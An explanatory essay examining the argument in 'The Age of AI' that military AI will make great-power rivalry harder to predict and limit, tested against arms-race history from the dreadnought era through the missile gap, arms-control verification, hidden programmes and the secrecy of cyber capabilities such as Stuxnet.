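# How AI Could Destabilise Security Relationships Between Great Powers

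## The claim and the terms it uses

Great powers are states strong enough to threaten the security of any other state. Today the term mainly means the United States, China and Russia. Great powers have long studied one another's armies, fleets and missiles to judge who would win a war and with what losses. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data or trial and error to do work that once needed human judgement, may make this harder to judge. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) set out this idea in a chapter of *The Age of AI* on security and world order. Henry Kissinger had been US national security adviser and secretary of state, Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher is a computer scientist.

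They claim that adding AI to conventional, nuclear and cyber forces will make relations between rivals harder to predict and keep steady, and conflicts harder to limit. They expect this even if governments hold back from weapons that choose their own targets. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, repeated the claim almost word for word. Neither text calls for a halt. The book argues that an American halt would leave the world less balanced, and that rivals should look for limits while they compete.

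### The argument in six steps

The authors do not number their argument. Laid out in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Peace among rivals rests on similar readings of their relative strength.
2. Earlier weapons advanced at a similar pace and in view, so rivals could make such readings.
3. Cyber capabilities (the knowledge, access and software needed to enter another party's computers and spy on or disrupt them) work best while they stay hidden.
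4. AI adds strength that outsiders cannot see and that its owners cannot fully predict.
5. Rivals therefore become harder to predict.
6. Speed, the delegation of decisions to machines and doubt about who attacked make conflicts harder to limit.

The claim starts from the balance of power, the distribution of strength among rivals. This balance restrains rivals only to the extent that they assess it similarly. Kissinger and colleagues argue that a working balance requires agreement on what counts as power and how far a state may use it, as well as matching estimates of who is stronger and what an attack would lead to. They think the risk of war through miscalculation is highest when those estimates diverge. For example, if one government believes it could take a disputed island in a month and the other believes it could hold the island for years, neither sees a reason to give way.

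The premise about earlier weapons is that rivals could gauge each other's capabilities and that their weapons advanced at a similar pace. The chapter's account of how rivals gauged each other supports only the first part. It describes conventional and nuclear weapons as existing in physical space, where an opponent can observe deployments and roughly calculate what they could do. Kissinger said more bluntly at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted". The account does not claim that rivals' weapons advanced at a similar pace, and the chapter's own history fits poorly with that idea. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and had much better means of delivery for some time afterwards. Equal pace is best treated as a stronger version of the premise,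 and the argument can probably do without it, since both sides can agree that one is ahead if the lead is in plain view.

In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a review of the book, Gardels credits the rough balance of the Cold War to direct contact between leaders and to arms control talks that counted warheads and launchers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The two countries have therefore lost some visibility into each other's arsenals for reasons unrelated to AI.

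States have no incentive to show their strength in cyber capabilities. Displaying a missile doesn't make it less effective, but a secret flaw in a rival's software may be worthless once the rival learns of it and repairs it. *The Age of AI* therefore says that cyber weapons draw an important part of their usefulness from "their opacity". Its example is Stuxnet, the sabotage of control computers in Iran's nuclear programme, which no government has formally acknowledged. A reviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations thought that Kissinger's earlier writing on the subject may have overstated how new cyber was, and that cyberattacks were mainly an economic threat, not an existential one. If so, hidden cyber strength causes a fairly small error in each side's estimate of the other.

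AI makes the estimate harder for both the observer and the owner. An owner can copy a trained system easily and run it on fairly small machines, so an outsider has little to count. Kissinger and colleagues ask whether leaders could know, without a war, that they had fallen behind a competitor who trained its AI in secret. The owner's difficulty is that a system that learns may do things in combat that it never did in tests. When two such systems meet, both governments may be unable to predict what will happen.

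This blindness may be only partial. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that analysts can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres from satellite images and public sources. They cannot easily learn from afar which algorithms run there and what those can do, though a few well-placed spies would help a good deal. The book itself predicts that AI's key innovations will be public to a significant extent, because civilian and military uses overlap and software spreads. If so, secrecy would hide the quality of a particular military system more than the general state of the art.

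An essay from the Hoover Institution retells Kissinger's argument with some sympathy, but its author doubts that technology settles wars. He borrows a comparison from the military historian Trevor Dupuy, in which Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow in 1812 at about 14 kilometres a day and Hitler's armoured forces managed about 10 in 1941. He also cites the analyst Stephen Biddle, who argues that doctrine and tactics matter far more to the outcome of battles than technical advantage. If skill and doctrine decide wars, hidden software upsets the balance less than Kissinger feared, but it also follows that counting tanks and aircraft never gave rivals a very reliable measure of each other's strength.

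"Harder to predict" covers both what a rival could do and what it would do. Secrecy affects estimates of what it could do. The worry about what it would do arises because strategists have always assumed a human opponent. When a fighter intercepts a jet near a border, or a warship sails through a contested waterway, commanders on the other side know how to interpret the signal. The authors doubt that an AI system at the controls would respond to such signals, or that an opponent could interpret its behaviour.

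The claim about limiting conflict does not depend on any of this. Two rivals could know each other's forces exactly and still lose control of a clash that machines fought faster than people could follow. The chapter's main example is cyber defence. A government fears that it will have no time to judge an incoming attack, so it builds a system that detects attacks and strikes back automatically. Its rival hears of this and builds one too. An error on either side could then start an exchange that nobody ordered, which the chapter compares to a "flash crash" set off by trading algorithms. Attackers in cyberspace can also hide their location, which makes attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) difficult, so a quick reply may hit the wrong party. In a CBS interview reported by Fortune (2023), Kissinger again said that AI's speed will be a problem in crises.

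### The vocabulary of deterrence

Most of the terms in this debate come from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. At the lecture in December 2021, the interviewer asked Kissinger whether anyone could prevent Russia from going into Ukraine. Kissinger thought it was possible, if Moscow was made to understand that it could not get what it wanted by force, or that it would lose too much by trying. Russia invaded two months later. Failures of deterrence are obvious, but nobody can prove that deterrence worked, because that would require showing what the opponent would otherwise have done.

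A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing such an attack. The United States protected this capability by spreading its weapons across land, sea and air, so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. The Soviet Union reportedly explored a system that, once people had switched it on, would detect a nuclear strike and issue launch orders without further human action.

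A first strike is a form of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's weapons and command systems. Strategists call an attack on what a society values, such as its cities, "countervalue". In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, Wilde extends these terms beyond nuclear war to Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine, which overwhelmingly targeted civilian infrastructure. A counterforce campaign would have concentrated on the Ukrainian military.

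Under mutual assured destruction, two rivals each have a second-strike capability, so neither can start a nuclear war and escape destruction. This explains why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the 1970s. Each stayed open to retaliation so that the other had less reason to fear a first strike. Schmidt later helped to write a proposal with a deliberately similar name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that the newer scheme relies on preventive sabotage, not retaliation. A state knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but it can sabotage an AI project only if it has noticed the project, which brings back the problem of hidden strength.

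Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines it more formally as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Two states with missile submarines hidden at sea can take time to check an alarm, but two that keep all their bombers on a few known airfields may lose them if they wait. Strategic stability is much narrower than peace, because rivals who have it may still fight with non-nuclear weapons.

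Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line a participant considers important. The obvious example is the use of a single small nuclear weapon in a conventional war. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had begun to move to "flexible response", which the Hoover Institution (2026) describes as relying on intermediate-range and tactical nuclear weapons to create options short of all-out nuclear war. Nobody knows whether a war would have stopped at one of those options, because no government has tried it.

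### What AI adds to each kind of force

*The Age of AI* uses fighter aircraft as its example from conventional forces. By 2021, AI pilots were beating experienced human pilots in simulated dogfights. A satellite photograph shows how many fighters are on an airfield but not how well their software performs in combat, so even an accurate count becomes a poorer guide to strength.

The worry about nuclear forces is mostly that AI could help an attacker find them. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive a first strike because the attacker does not know where they are. Schmidt argues that if AI-enabled intelligence and targeting systems could locate them, they would put a state's second-strike capability at greater risk and undermine the mutual vulnerability that many strategists regard as a source of stability. He adds that some of these concerns are largely theoretical for now. In a later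 conversation at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), he was also fairly relaxed about AI inside existing nuclear weapons systems because they still depended on floppy disks, which are harder to hack, though he expected that to change.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, tentatively suggests that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. If he is right, the danger comes less from the technology itself than from its effect on governments that already feel vulnerable.

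In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws that people would otherwise have to find. Attackers can exploit these flaws, and defenders can repair them. Kissinger and colleagues still say the attacker has an inherent advantage, because the attacker chooses the target and the defender has to protect everything.

The three kinds of force also affect one another. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) consider the usual talk of cyberwar overblown, because cyber operations mostly complement other forms of power. They make an exception for nuclear crises, where they argue that cyberattacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons or command systems undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

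### Prediction, war and limits

The claim that war becomes "more likely" is separate from the two claims in the book's central sentence. How predictable rivals are depends on how well each can estimate the other's strength and conduct. The likelihood of war depends on how often their disputes turn into fighting, and how limited a war is depends on how far the fighting spreads once it begins. These can change in different directions, and the book's history includes cases where they did.

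During the Cold War, no leader could know what would follow a "limited" use of nuclear weapons. In Korea, American policymakers accepted tens of thousands of casualties in conventional battles rather than use nuclear weapons and face that uncertainty and moral condemnation. Uncertainty seems to have kept that war limited. Delaney argues that uncertainty makes war more likely, because rivals who disagree about their relative strength find it harder to negotiate a settlement. Both effects may be real, so evidence that AI increases uncertainty does not by itself show that war is becoming more likely.

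Gardels reports a view among historians that uncertainty about the balance of power brought on the First World War. Kissinger and his co-authors emphasise instead that inflexible diplomacy, advanced weapons and hair-trigger mobilisation plans turned a minor crisis into a general war. If their version is right, the war supports the claim about limiting conflict but lends little support to the claim about hidden strength.

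*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as a domain where opponents are difficult to deter, warning of attacks is difficult and signalling intent is problematic. Yet it also describes such conflict as escalating only within cyberspace and "not yet out of it". By that account, cyber conflict had stayed within cyberspace at least up to 2025, even with secrecy and frequent attacks.

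The distinction also affects what an experiment can show. In a war game, players usually start in a crisis, so the results are evidence of how far they would escalate, but not of how often such crises would arise.

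## Whether rivals' weapons used to develop in step and in view

The historical premise has two parts, similar pace and mutual visibility, which don't always go together. The Soviet Union caught up with the American atomic bomb largely out of sight. China has been able to look at American stealth fighters for years but, according to Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, still struggles to build their equal.

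The claim that rivals' weapons developed in step holds up fairly well from 1906 to the 1970s. The claim that they developed in view holds for some weapons in some years, but it fails badly in the late 1950s for the weapon that American leaders feared most.

### Why rivals kept pace and could watch each other

Before a navy could build more battleships, its suppliers had to enlarge their slipways, gun shops and armour mills, which took years. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, describes how the British Admiralty followed this expansion in Germany with very little spying. Britain had no secret service until late 1909, and the navy had £500 a year for secret work. Its intelligence staff read German naval laws, parliamentary debates and shipbuilding journals, and its attaché in Berlin toured the shipyards. Krupp, the firm that made most of the German navy's heavy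 guns, often let foreign officers inspect its works at Essen, perhaps in the hope of orders. Visitors could easily see the works growing, by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908.

Rivals could also track weapons programmes through public spending. German law set how many large ships the navy would start building each year, and parliament had to approve the funds.

Long-range missiles were harder to watch, but they too needed large sites and long building times. In September 1961 the American intelligence agencies described the Soviet launch sites in a joint assessment, which the State Department has since published as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Even the simpler sites took about two years to build and had rail spurs, extensive support buildings and anti-aircraft missiles nearby. Their paired launch pads closely resembled a pair at the Soviet test range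 at Tyuratam, so analysts knew what to look for. The Americans also tracked missile tests, counting 39 launches from Tyuratam between January and mid-September 1961, and could tell roughly which had failed.

Rivals kept pace partly because they drew on the same ideas. In 1903 the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti publicised the idea of a battleship armed almost entirely with heavy guns, and within two years the British, Japanese and American navies were all working on such ships. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and soon recognised that a bomb was possible in theory. Once one state had a working weapon, the others also knew that it could be built, so they had less doubt than the first builder.

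Theft also helped rivals keep pace. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Ord concludes that even a project with that level of security would leak its key ideas fast enough for rivals to stay close behind. This supports the claim that rivals' weapons developed in step, but it fits less well with the claim that they developed in view, because the United States had no view of the Soviet programme comparable to the one Soviet spies had of the American programme.

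### Battleships after HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain laid the keel of HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905, and the ship entered service in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, while a typical battleship of the time carried four and a mixture of smaller ones, and its turbine engines could sustain almost 21 knots. 1914-1918-Online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) explains that the design made every existing battleship obsolete. Britain had the most battleships, so critics accused the navy of throwing away its lead.

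Germany responded with *Nassau*, its first ship of the new type to enter service. Weapons and Warfare dates the laying of its keel to July 1907 and its completion to October 1909, less than three years after *Dreadnought*. *Nassau*'s twelve guns were of a smaller calibre than *Dreadnought*'s, and it kept the older piston engines. But the two navies were now building the same kind of ship, and each knew the other was doing so.

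Britain built large warships faster than Germany did. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, recounts that the German navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and that the law of 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with lighter armour) in service, and Germany had 17. Including ships under construction, the figures were 45 and 26. Bönker writes that clear-headed observers in both countries had recognised almost at once that Germany could not win this race.

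Even so, the British badly misjudged German shipbuilding in 1909. They had expected Germany to have 13 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned contracts for two battleships that it should not have ordered until the following April. The British attaché confirmed the story. German authorities refused to let him into the Schichau yard in Danzig, so Trevor Dawson, an arms manufacturer who gathered information for the Admiralty, walked out on the ice in front of the yard and saw the keel of a large battleship on the slipway. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for half a year's work, which was about as much as the principal British arms firms together used in a year.

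The Admiralty now calculated that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and could have 21, while Britain would have 18. After a public panic and a bitter dispute in the cabinet, Britain ordered eight for 1909, up from two the year before.

In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten. Seligmann shows that the British reports were nevertheless largely correct. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted to parliament in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, and said he had done so to get a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would also be finished early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship, much longer than the British thought. British visitors had seen the yards' excellent slipways and gun shops, but not the navy's habit of changing designs halfway through or the late deliveries from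 a cartel that made nearly all the navy's armour plate and had little reason to hurry.

Although this was about as open as an arms race has ever been, with a published timetable and guided tours of the main gun factory, the British forecast was 70 per cent too high. The British knew fairly well how many ships Germany already had, but they based their decision on the forecast of how many it would have three years later.

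### Bombs and missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union also developed their main weapons within a few years of each other, as the dates below show. The missile dates are for the first successful long-range test flights.

| Weapon | First state | Second state | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship with all heavy guns, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
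| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage thermonuclear device, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A thermonuclear bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms, which can release hundreds of times as much energy. The Soviet Union tested a simpler device with some fusion fuel in August 1953, and counting that test would make the gap between the first American and Soviet thermonuclear tests nine months instead of three years. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a warhead to another continent in about half an hour.

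The intervals were short, but neither side had a good view of what was coming. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States found out a few days later, when a patrol aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere were impossible to hide from a rival with the right instruments, so each government soon learned that the other had a new weapon, but it could not learn from a test how many the other would build, or how soon.

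Comparing the dates of first tests also tends to make rivals look more equal than they were. Two states can test a weapon within months of each other and then have very unequal forces for years, since one may build hundreds and the other a handful. American intelligence made its largest mistake of the period over this difference between testing a weapon and building it in large numbers.

### The missile gap

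The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread among Americans from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs earlier and in greater numbers than the United States. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* traces this belief to a comparison between the missiles the United States had planned and "reasonable, although erroneous estimates" of what the Soviet Union would have. The Soviet Union had flown an ICBM first and then put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the impression that the Soviet lead was growing.

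Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the alleged missile gap for the agency in 1968. His papers, released with the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970), show how far estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles operational at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
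| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

The first figure is for missiles and the other two are for launchers, so they are not strictly comparable. A CIA (1975) history explains that the agencies began to put launchers first in late 1959 because a missile without a launcher has little military use. But the launcher estimate of February 1960 was still between six and twenty times the number that the agencies accepted the following year. Even 10–25 proved somewhat high, as later accounts usually put the force at four to six launchers.

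In a February 1961 briefing note from the same papers, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, explained that the agencies had monitored Soviet test flights and had photographs of the test range. From these they could estimate the missile's range, accuracy and reliability with some confidence. Their evidence about production and deployment was fragmentary, and Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missile was too important to leave out and defence planners needed a figure. The agencies could not search most of the country, so they did not take the lack of evidence for missile sites to mean that there were none.

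The agencies also made up for missing evidence by assuming what Soviet leaders would want. A large ICBM force would have let Moscow escape its strategic inferiority, and Soviet industry seemed able to build one, so the estimates projected a large and steady build-up. By September 1961 the agencies had concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were powerful but very cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model. Photographs taken in 1958 could not have revealed that decision.

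Analysts could interpret the same evidence differently. An interagency group concluded in April 1960 that the test range was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union, yet the official estimate stayed largely the same through that year's presidential election. British intelligence used much the same raw evidence and was more accurate on ICBMs, but did poorly on shorter-range missiles. In September 1961 the US Air Force's intelligence chief still maintained that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. This was partly because he took its aggressive foreign policy as a sign of "a substantial ICBM capability", an inference Khrushchev had every reason to encourage.

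Soviet secrecy made the affair possible, though it does not fully explain it. Bird (2013) writes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the United States had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union, and that the breakthrough came with the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, another mission in late 1961 was needed to establish that no missiles were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia. According to the September estimate, the United States had good coverage of just over half the areas where missile sites were most likely.

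The secrecy did not cover every weapon equally. The State Department text records that the new evidence "strongly supports" the earlier estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, with about 250–300 launchers in place, most of them within range of Europe. The Americans had been roughly right about this force of hundreds, though they had been wildly wrong about another that numbered perhaps half a dozen.

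### From photographs to agreed numbers

According to Stoertz, American intelligence could keep a fairly accurate and current count of Soviet ICBM launchers after 1961, though the air force went on disputing some figures. The Soviet Union flew its own photographic satellites from 1962.

Rivals could count each other's missile launchers because a silo is a concrete shaft that takes many months to dig, stays where it is and shows up in satellite photographs. The missiles were harder to count because they could be kept in a shed. Negotiators therefore limited launchers, even though generals on both sides cared more about the warheads.

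*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) describes an early, informal understanding between the two governments that neither would interfere with the other's surveillance of its territory. In 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year interim agreement on offensive weapons made this an obligation. The interim agreement froze the number of land-based ICBM launchers at 1,054 on the American side and about 1,618 on the Soviet side, including those under construction. Each side would check the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to hide its launchers deliberately.

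Soviet negotiators did not provide official figures for their own forces in 1972, so the talks relied largely on American numbers. The two sides first exchanged formal data on their arsenals with the second agreement, in 1979. By then they shared a set of figures, which they had not done in the 1950s. Later treaties, up to New START, added inspections and regular exchanges of data.

Kissinger and Allison conclude that limits emerged where each side could feasibly verify what its opponent was doing. The limits also made verification easier, because they included a ban on concealment. Part of the visibility that *The Age of AI* attributes to the physical nature of nuclear weapons came from a bargain between the two governments.

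The count also could not show how many warheads each missile carried. In 1970 the United States had begun to fit missiles with three warheads that could strike separate targets, and a satellite photograph of a closed silo looks the same whether the missile inside carries one or three. If a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the 1979 agreement counted every launcher for that type as having them. Both sides could accept the resulting number, although it was partly a convention.

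### Programmes that stayed hidden

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in the same year as the first missile agreement. It then expanded its own programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth about the leak, but Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

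Satellites passed over these sites for all those years, but a plant for growing dangerous bacteria can look much like a plant for making vaccines, and the treaty provided for no inspections. Even a large, physical weapons programme could therefore escape the kind of counting that worked for missiles.

Codebreaking comes closer to the modern case. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read much of the traffic that Germany had enciphered with its Enigma machines. Germany kept using the machines until the end of the war, and the British public learned of the achievement only in the 1970s. German codebreakers read British convoy messages until Britain changed its codes in 1943. Counting each side's submarines and escorts would have given reasonable totals but missed one of the main factors that determined which side found the other. In the Pacific, American codebreakers learned that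 Japan was about to attack Midway in June 1942, and the Japanese navy lost four aircraft carriers to an American force that had three. Like cyber capabilities, codebreaking also loses most of its value once the victim discovers it.

Stealth aircraft are a mixed example, because the United States developed the F-117 in secret but drew on published science. The aircraft, built to reflect very little radar energy back to the sender, first flew in 1981. The US Air Force kept it at a remote base in Nevada, flew it mostly at night and did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Some of the mathematics behind its design came from work that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in 1962.

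Once such aircraft were public, rivals still could not easily copy them. Gilli and Gilli note that Imperial Germany could match the British dreadnought design within a few years, but argue that weapons have since become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), an interview with the two researchers, applies the same argument to industrial espionage and reverse engineering. If they are right, two of the forces that had kept rivals in step were weakening well before AI became a factor. However, their argument is about complicated machines and does not necessarily apply to software, which a thief can copy whole.

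### Visible races and war

The Anglo-German race was easy to observe, and it ended in 1914 with the two countries at war. Bönker does not think the race caused the decision to fight, because governments had learned to set the issue aside by then. He does think it left a climate of distrust that narrowed the room for diplomacy. Germany could see that it was behind, and he thinks the outcome of the race fed a panic among German elites that their country was losing its place as a world power.

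Military Strategy Magazine reports a broader view that fear of falling behind Russia, France and Britain in the arms race drove Germany's key decisions before the First World War. On this view, a clear picture of a rival's growing strength made war more attractive, because a government that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now.

During the missile gap, by contrast, American leaders had very little reliable information about Soviet strength for about four years, and no war followed. Two cases cannot settle how visibility affects the risk of war, but they do show that rivals who can count each other's weapons are not necessarily safe.

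### What rivals could count

Even the best weapons counts revealed little about how well the forces would work. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, passed on material about Soviet readiness. According to a second Weapons and Warfare page, it showed that submarines were stuck in port, few bombers were on alert and the early warning system had gaps. American officials were slow to absorb this, partly because it clashed sharply with their expectations and partly because they were not yet sure of Penkovsky.

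Better cameras narrowed this gap. National Reconnaissance, a journal on the history of American spy satellites, credits Corona with an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles. It adds that the United States needed the finer resolution and longer missions of two later satellites, Gambit and Hexagon, to judge the state of Soviet strategic forces.

Intentions were harder still to judge, and governments often stopped trying. During the scare of 1909 a British Foreign Office clerk, Gerald Spicer, wrote that what mattered about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", rather than what they said they had built or what they intended. This rule was sensible for a cautious navy, but it led the British to prepare for 17 German ships when there would be ten. Much the same rule led the Americans to prepare for well over a hundred Soviet launchers when there were a few.

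The premise still holds in a narrower form. Great powers tended to acquire similar major weapons within one to four years of each other. They could count large deployed weapons with few serious errors, such as battleships throughout the period and missile launchers from about 1961. Their forecasts were much less accurate. They often could not learn the quality and readiness of a rival's forces, the state of its codebreaking or its leaders' plans, and they could miss an entire biological weapons programme.

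The contrast with AI is therefore less sharp than Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher make it. Rivals have always had to guess at much of each other's strength, but they could count enough weapons to support treaties and, as in 1961, to correct the worst mistakes. AI would weaken that check to the extent that military strength moves from ships and silos into software.

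## Why cyber capabilities lose value when they are shown

Cyber capabilities, like wartime codebreaking, lose most of their value once the victim discovers them. Governments therefore hide them, and each side has to judge the balance of power without knowing what the other could disable.

### What a cyber capability consists of

A cyber capability usually combines four things, and losing one of them can be enough to make it useless.

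| Part | What it is | What a defender can do after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A mistake in software, or in how people use it | Repair the software or change the practice |
| Access | A way into a particular network | Close it and search for others |
| Software | The code that spies on or disables the target | Recognise and block it, or copy it |
| Knowledge of the target | How the machines are arranged and which ones matter | Rearrange them or add a manual backup |

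The most valuable flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to the people who could repair them. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, such a flaw could sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing after publication. That overstates the loss a little, because many owners are slow to install repairs and the flaw still works on their computers. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications for the United States, had reportedly exploited for years. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool, which gave its rivals a working copy. By the end of June other attackers had used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive outbreaks that Western governments blamed on North Korea and Russia respectively. Both reached many computers whose owners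 had not installed Microsoft's repair.

Access to a target's network and knowledge of it are slow to replace. Buchanan points out in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that states used to develop weapons at home and send them abroad when needed. To prepare a precise cyberattack, a state usually has to enter the target's network, study it and sometimes test its code on a replica. It cannot easily use the resulting attack against a different target. The target may also spoil the work by accident, for instance by replacing old computers, so even the attacking state can know only roughly what its cyber capabilities are worth at any given time.

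Missiles lose much less value than cyber capabilities when they are shown. The Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and journalists, who learned nothing that would help to stop one in flight. Gartzke and Lindsay consider nuclear weapons unusual in this respect, because defence against them is nearly hopeless and a single missile that gets through can destroy a city. Most conventional weapons lose some of their value when an opponent studies them, but they still work. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) makes this point about a new tank.

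However, a parade did not prove that a weapon worked or was in service. In 1965 the Soviet Union displayed a rocket that had never flown and whose development it had already cancelled. Gartzke and Lindsay also overstate how open the Cold War was when they write that both superpowers let observers evaluate their nuclear forces. That is reasonably accurate for the years of satellite photography, but not for the missile gap. The contrast with cyber capabilities still holds, because Moscow could show a real missile and still be able to use it.

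A government that wants to deter a rival by threatening its power grid cannot display the weapon as it would in a military parade. A vague threat sounds like a bluff, but one detailed enough to convince the rival's engineers also shows them what to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The stronger side would like to prove its strength and settle the dispute without fighting, but the weaker side cannot credibly promise not to fix its defences after seeing the proof. They compare this to 1941, when Japan could not warn the United States about Pearl Harbor because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

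They conclude that cyber operations are more useful for winning a conflict than for threatening an opponent, but they allow for exceptions. If the victim cannot quickly remove what an attacker has planted in its systems, a threat could work for a short time even after the attacker reveals the intrusion. Criminals who lock a company's files can also coerce it into paying, as long as they demand less than it would cost to rebuild the system.

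### Stuxnet

Stuxnet shows how much a state can lose when a cyber operation is exposed. Researchers and journalists widely attribute the operation to the United States and Israel. The software sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and its engineers may well have blamed faulty parts.

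A security company in Belarus identified Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant it targeted. Researchers then found that it exploited four zero-day vulnerabilities. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, it had taken years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and patches followed within weeks of its discovery. Anyone could now download the code and study it.

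The exposure also benefited the United States, because other governments learned how capable its operators probably were. Gartzke and Lindsay think this reputation may discourage some serious attacks. But they add that American officials had not intended the disclosure and deplored it, which suggests that those officials valued the methods more than the reputation. A rival still cannot tell from reading about Stuxnet which of its own systems American operators have entered since.

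### When states reveal secret weapons

Green and Long study "clandestine capabilities", military tools that may stop working once an opponent understands them. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that in a long peacetime rivalry, a government may gain more by revealing such a tool to impress its opponent than it loses by making the tool less useful in a possible war. This qualifies the view most scholars had held, that states have little reason to reveal these tools.

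"Conceal or Reveal?", a paper by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, predicts that a state's decision to reveal a secret military capability depends on two things. The first is how unique the capability is, since a state loses less by exposing it if it has another way to get the same result. The second is how well the opponent would respond. The state also loses less if the countermeasure is expensive or the opponent's bureaucracy is likely to resist it. The paper's main evidence is an extended study of how the United States hunted Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War.

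American forces tracked Soviet submarines very successfully in the 1960s but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its boats quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret. The Soviet navy responded, and Green and Long write that the United States needed years to recover part of its lost advantage.

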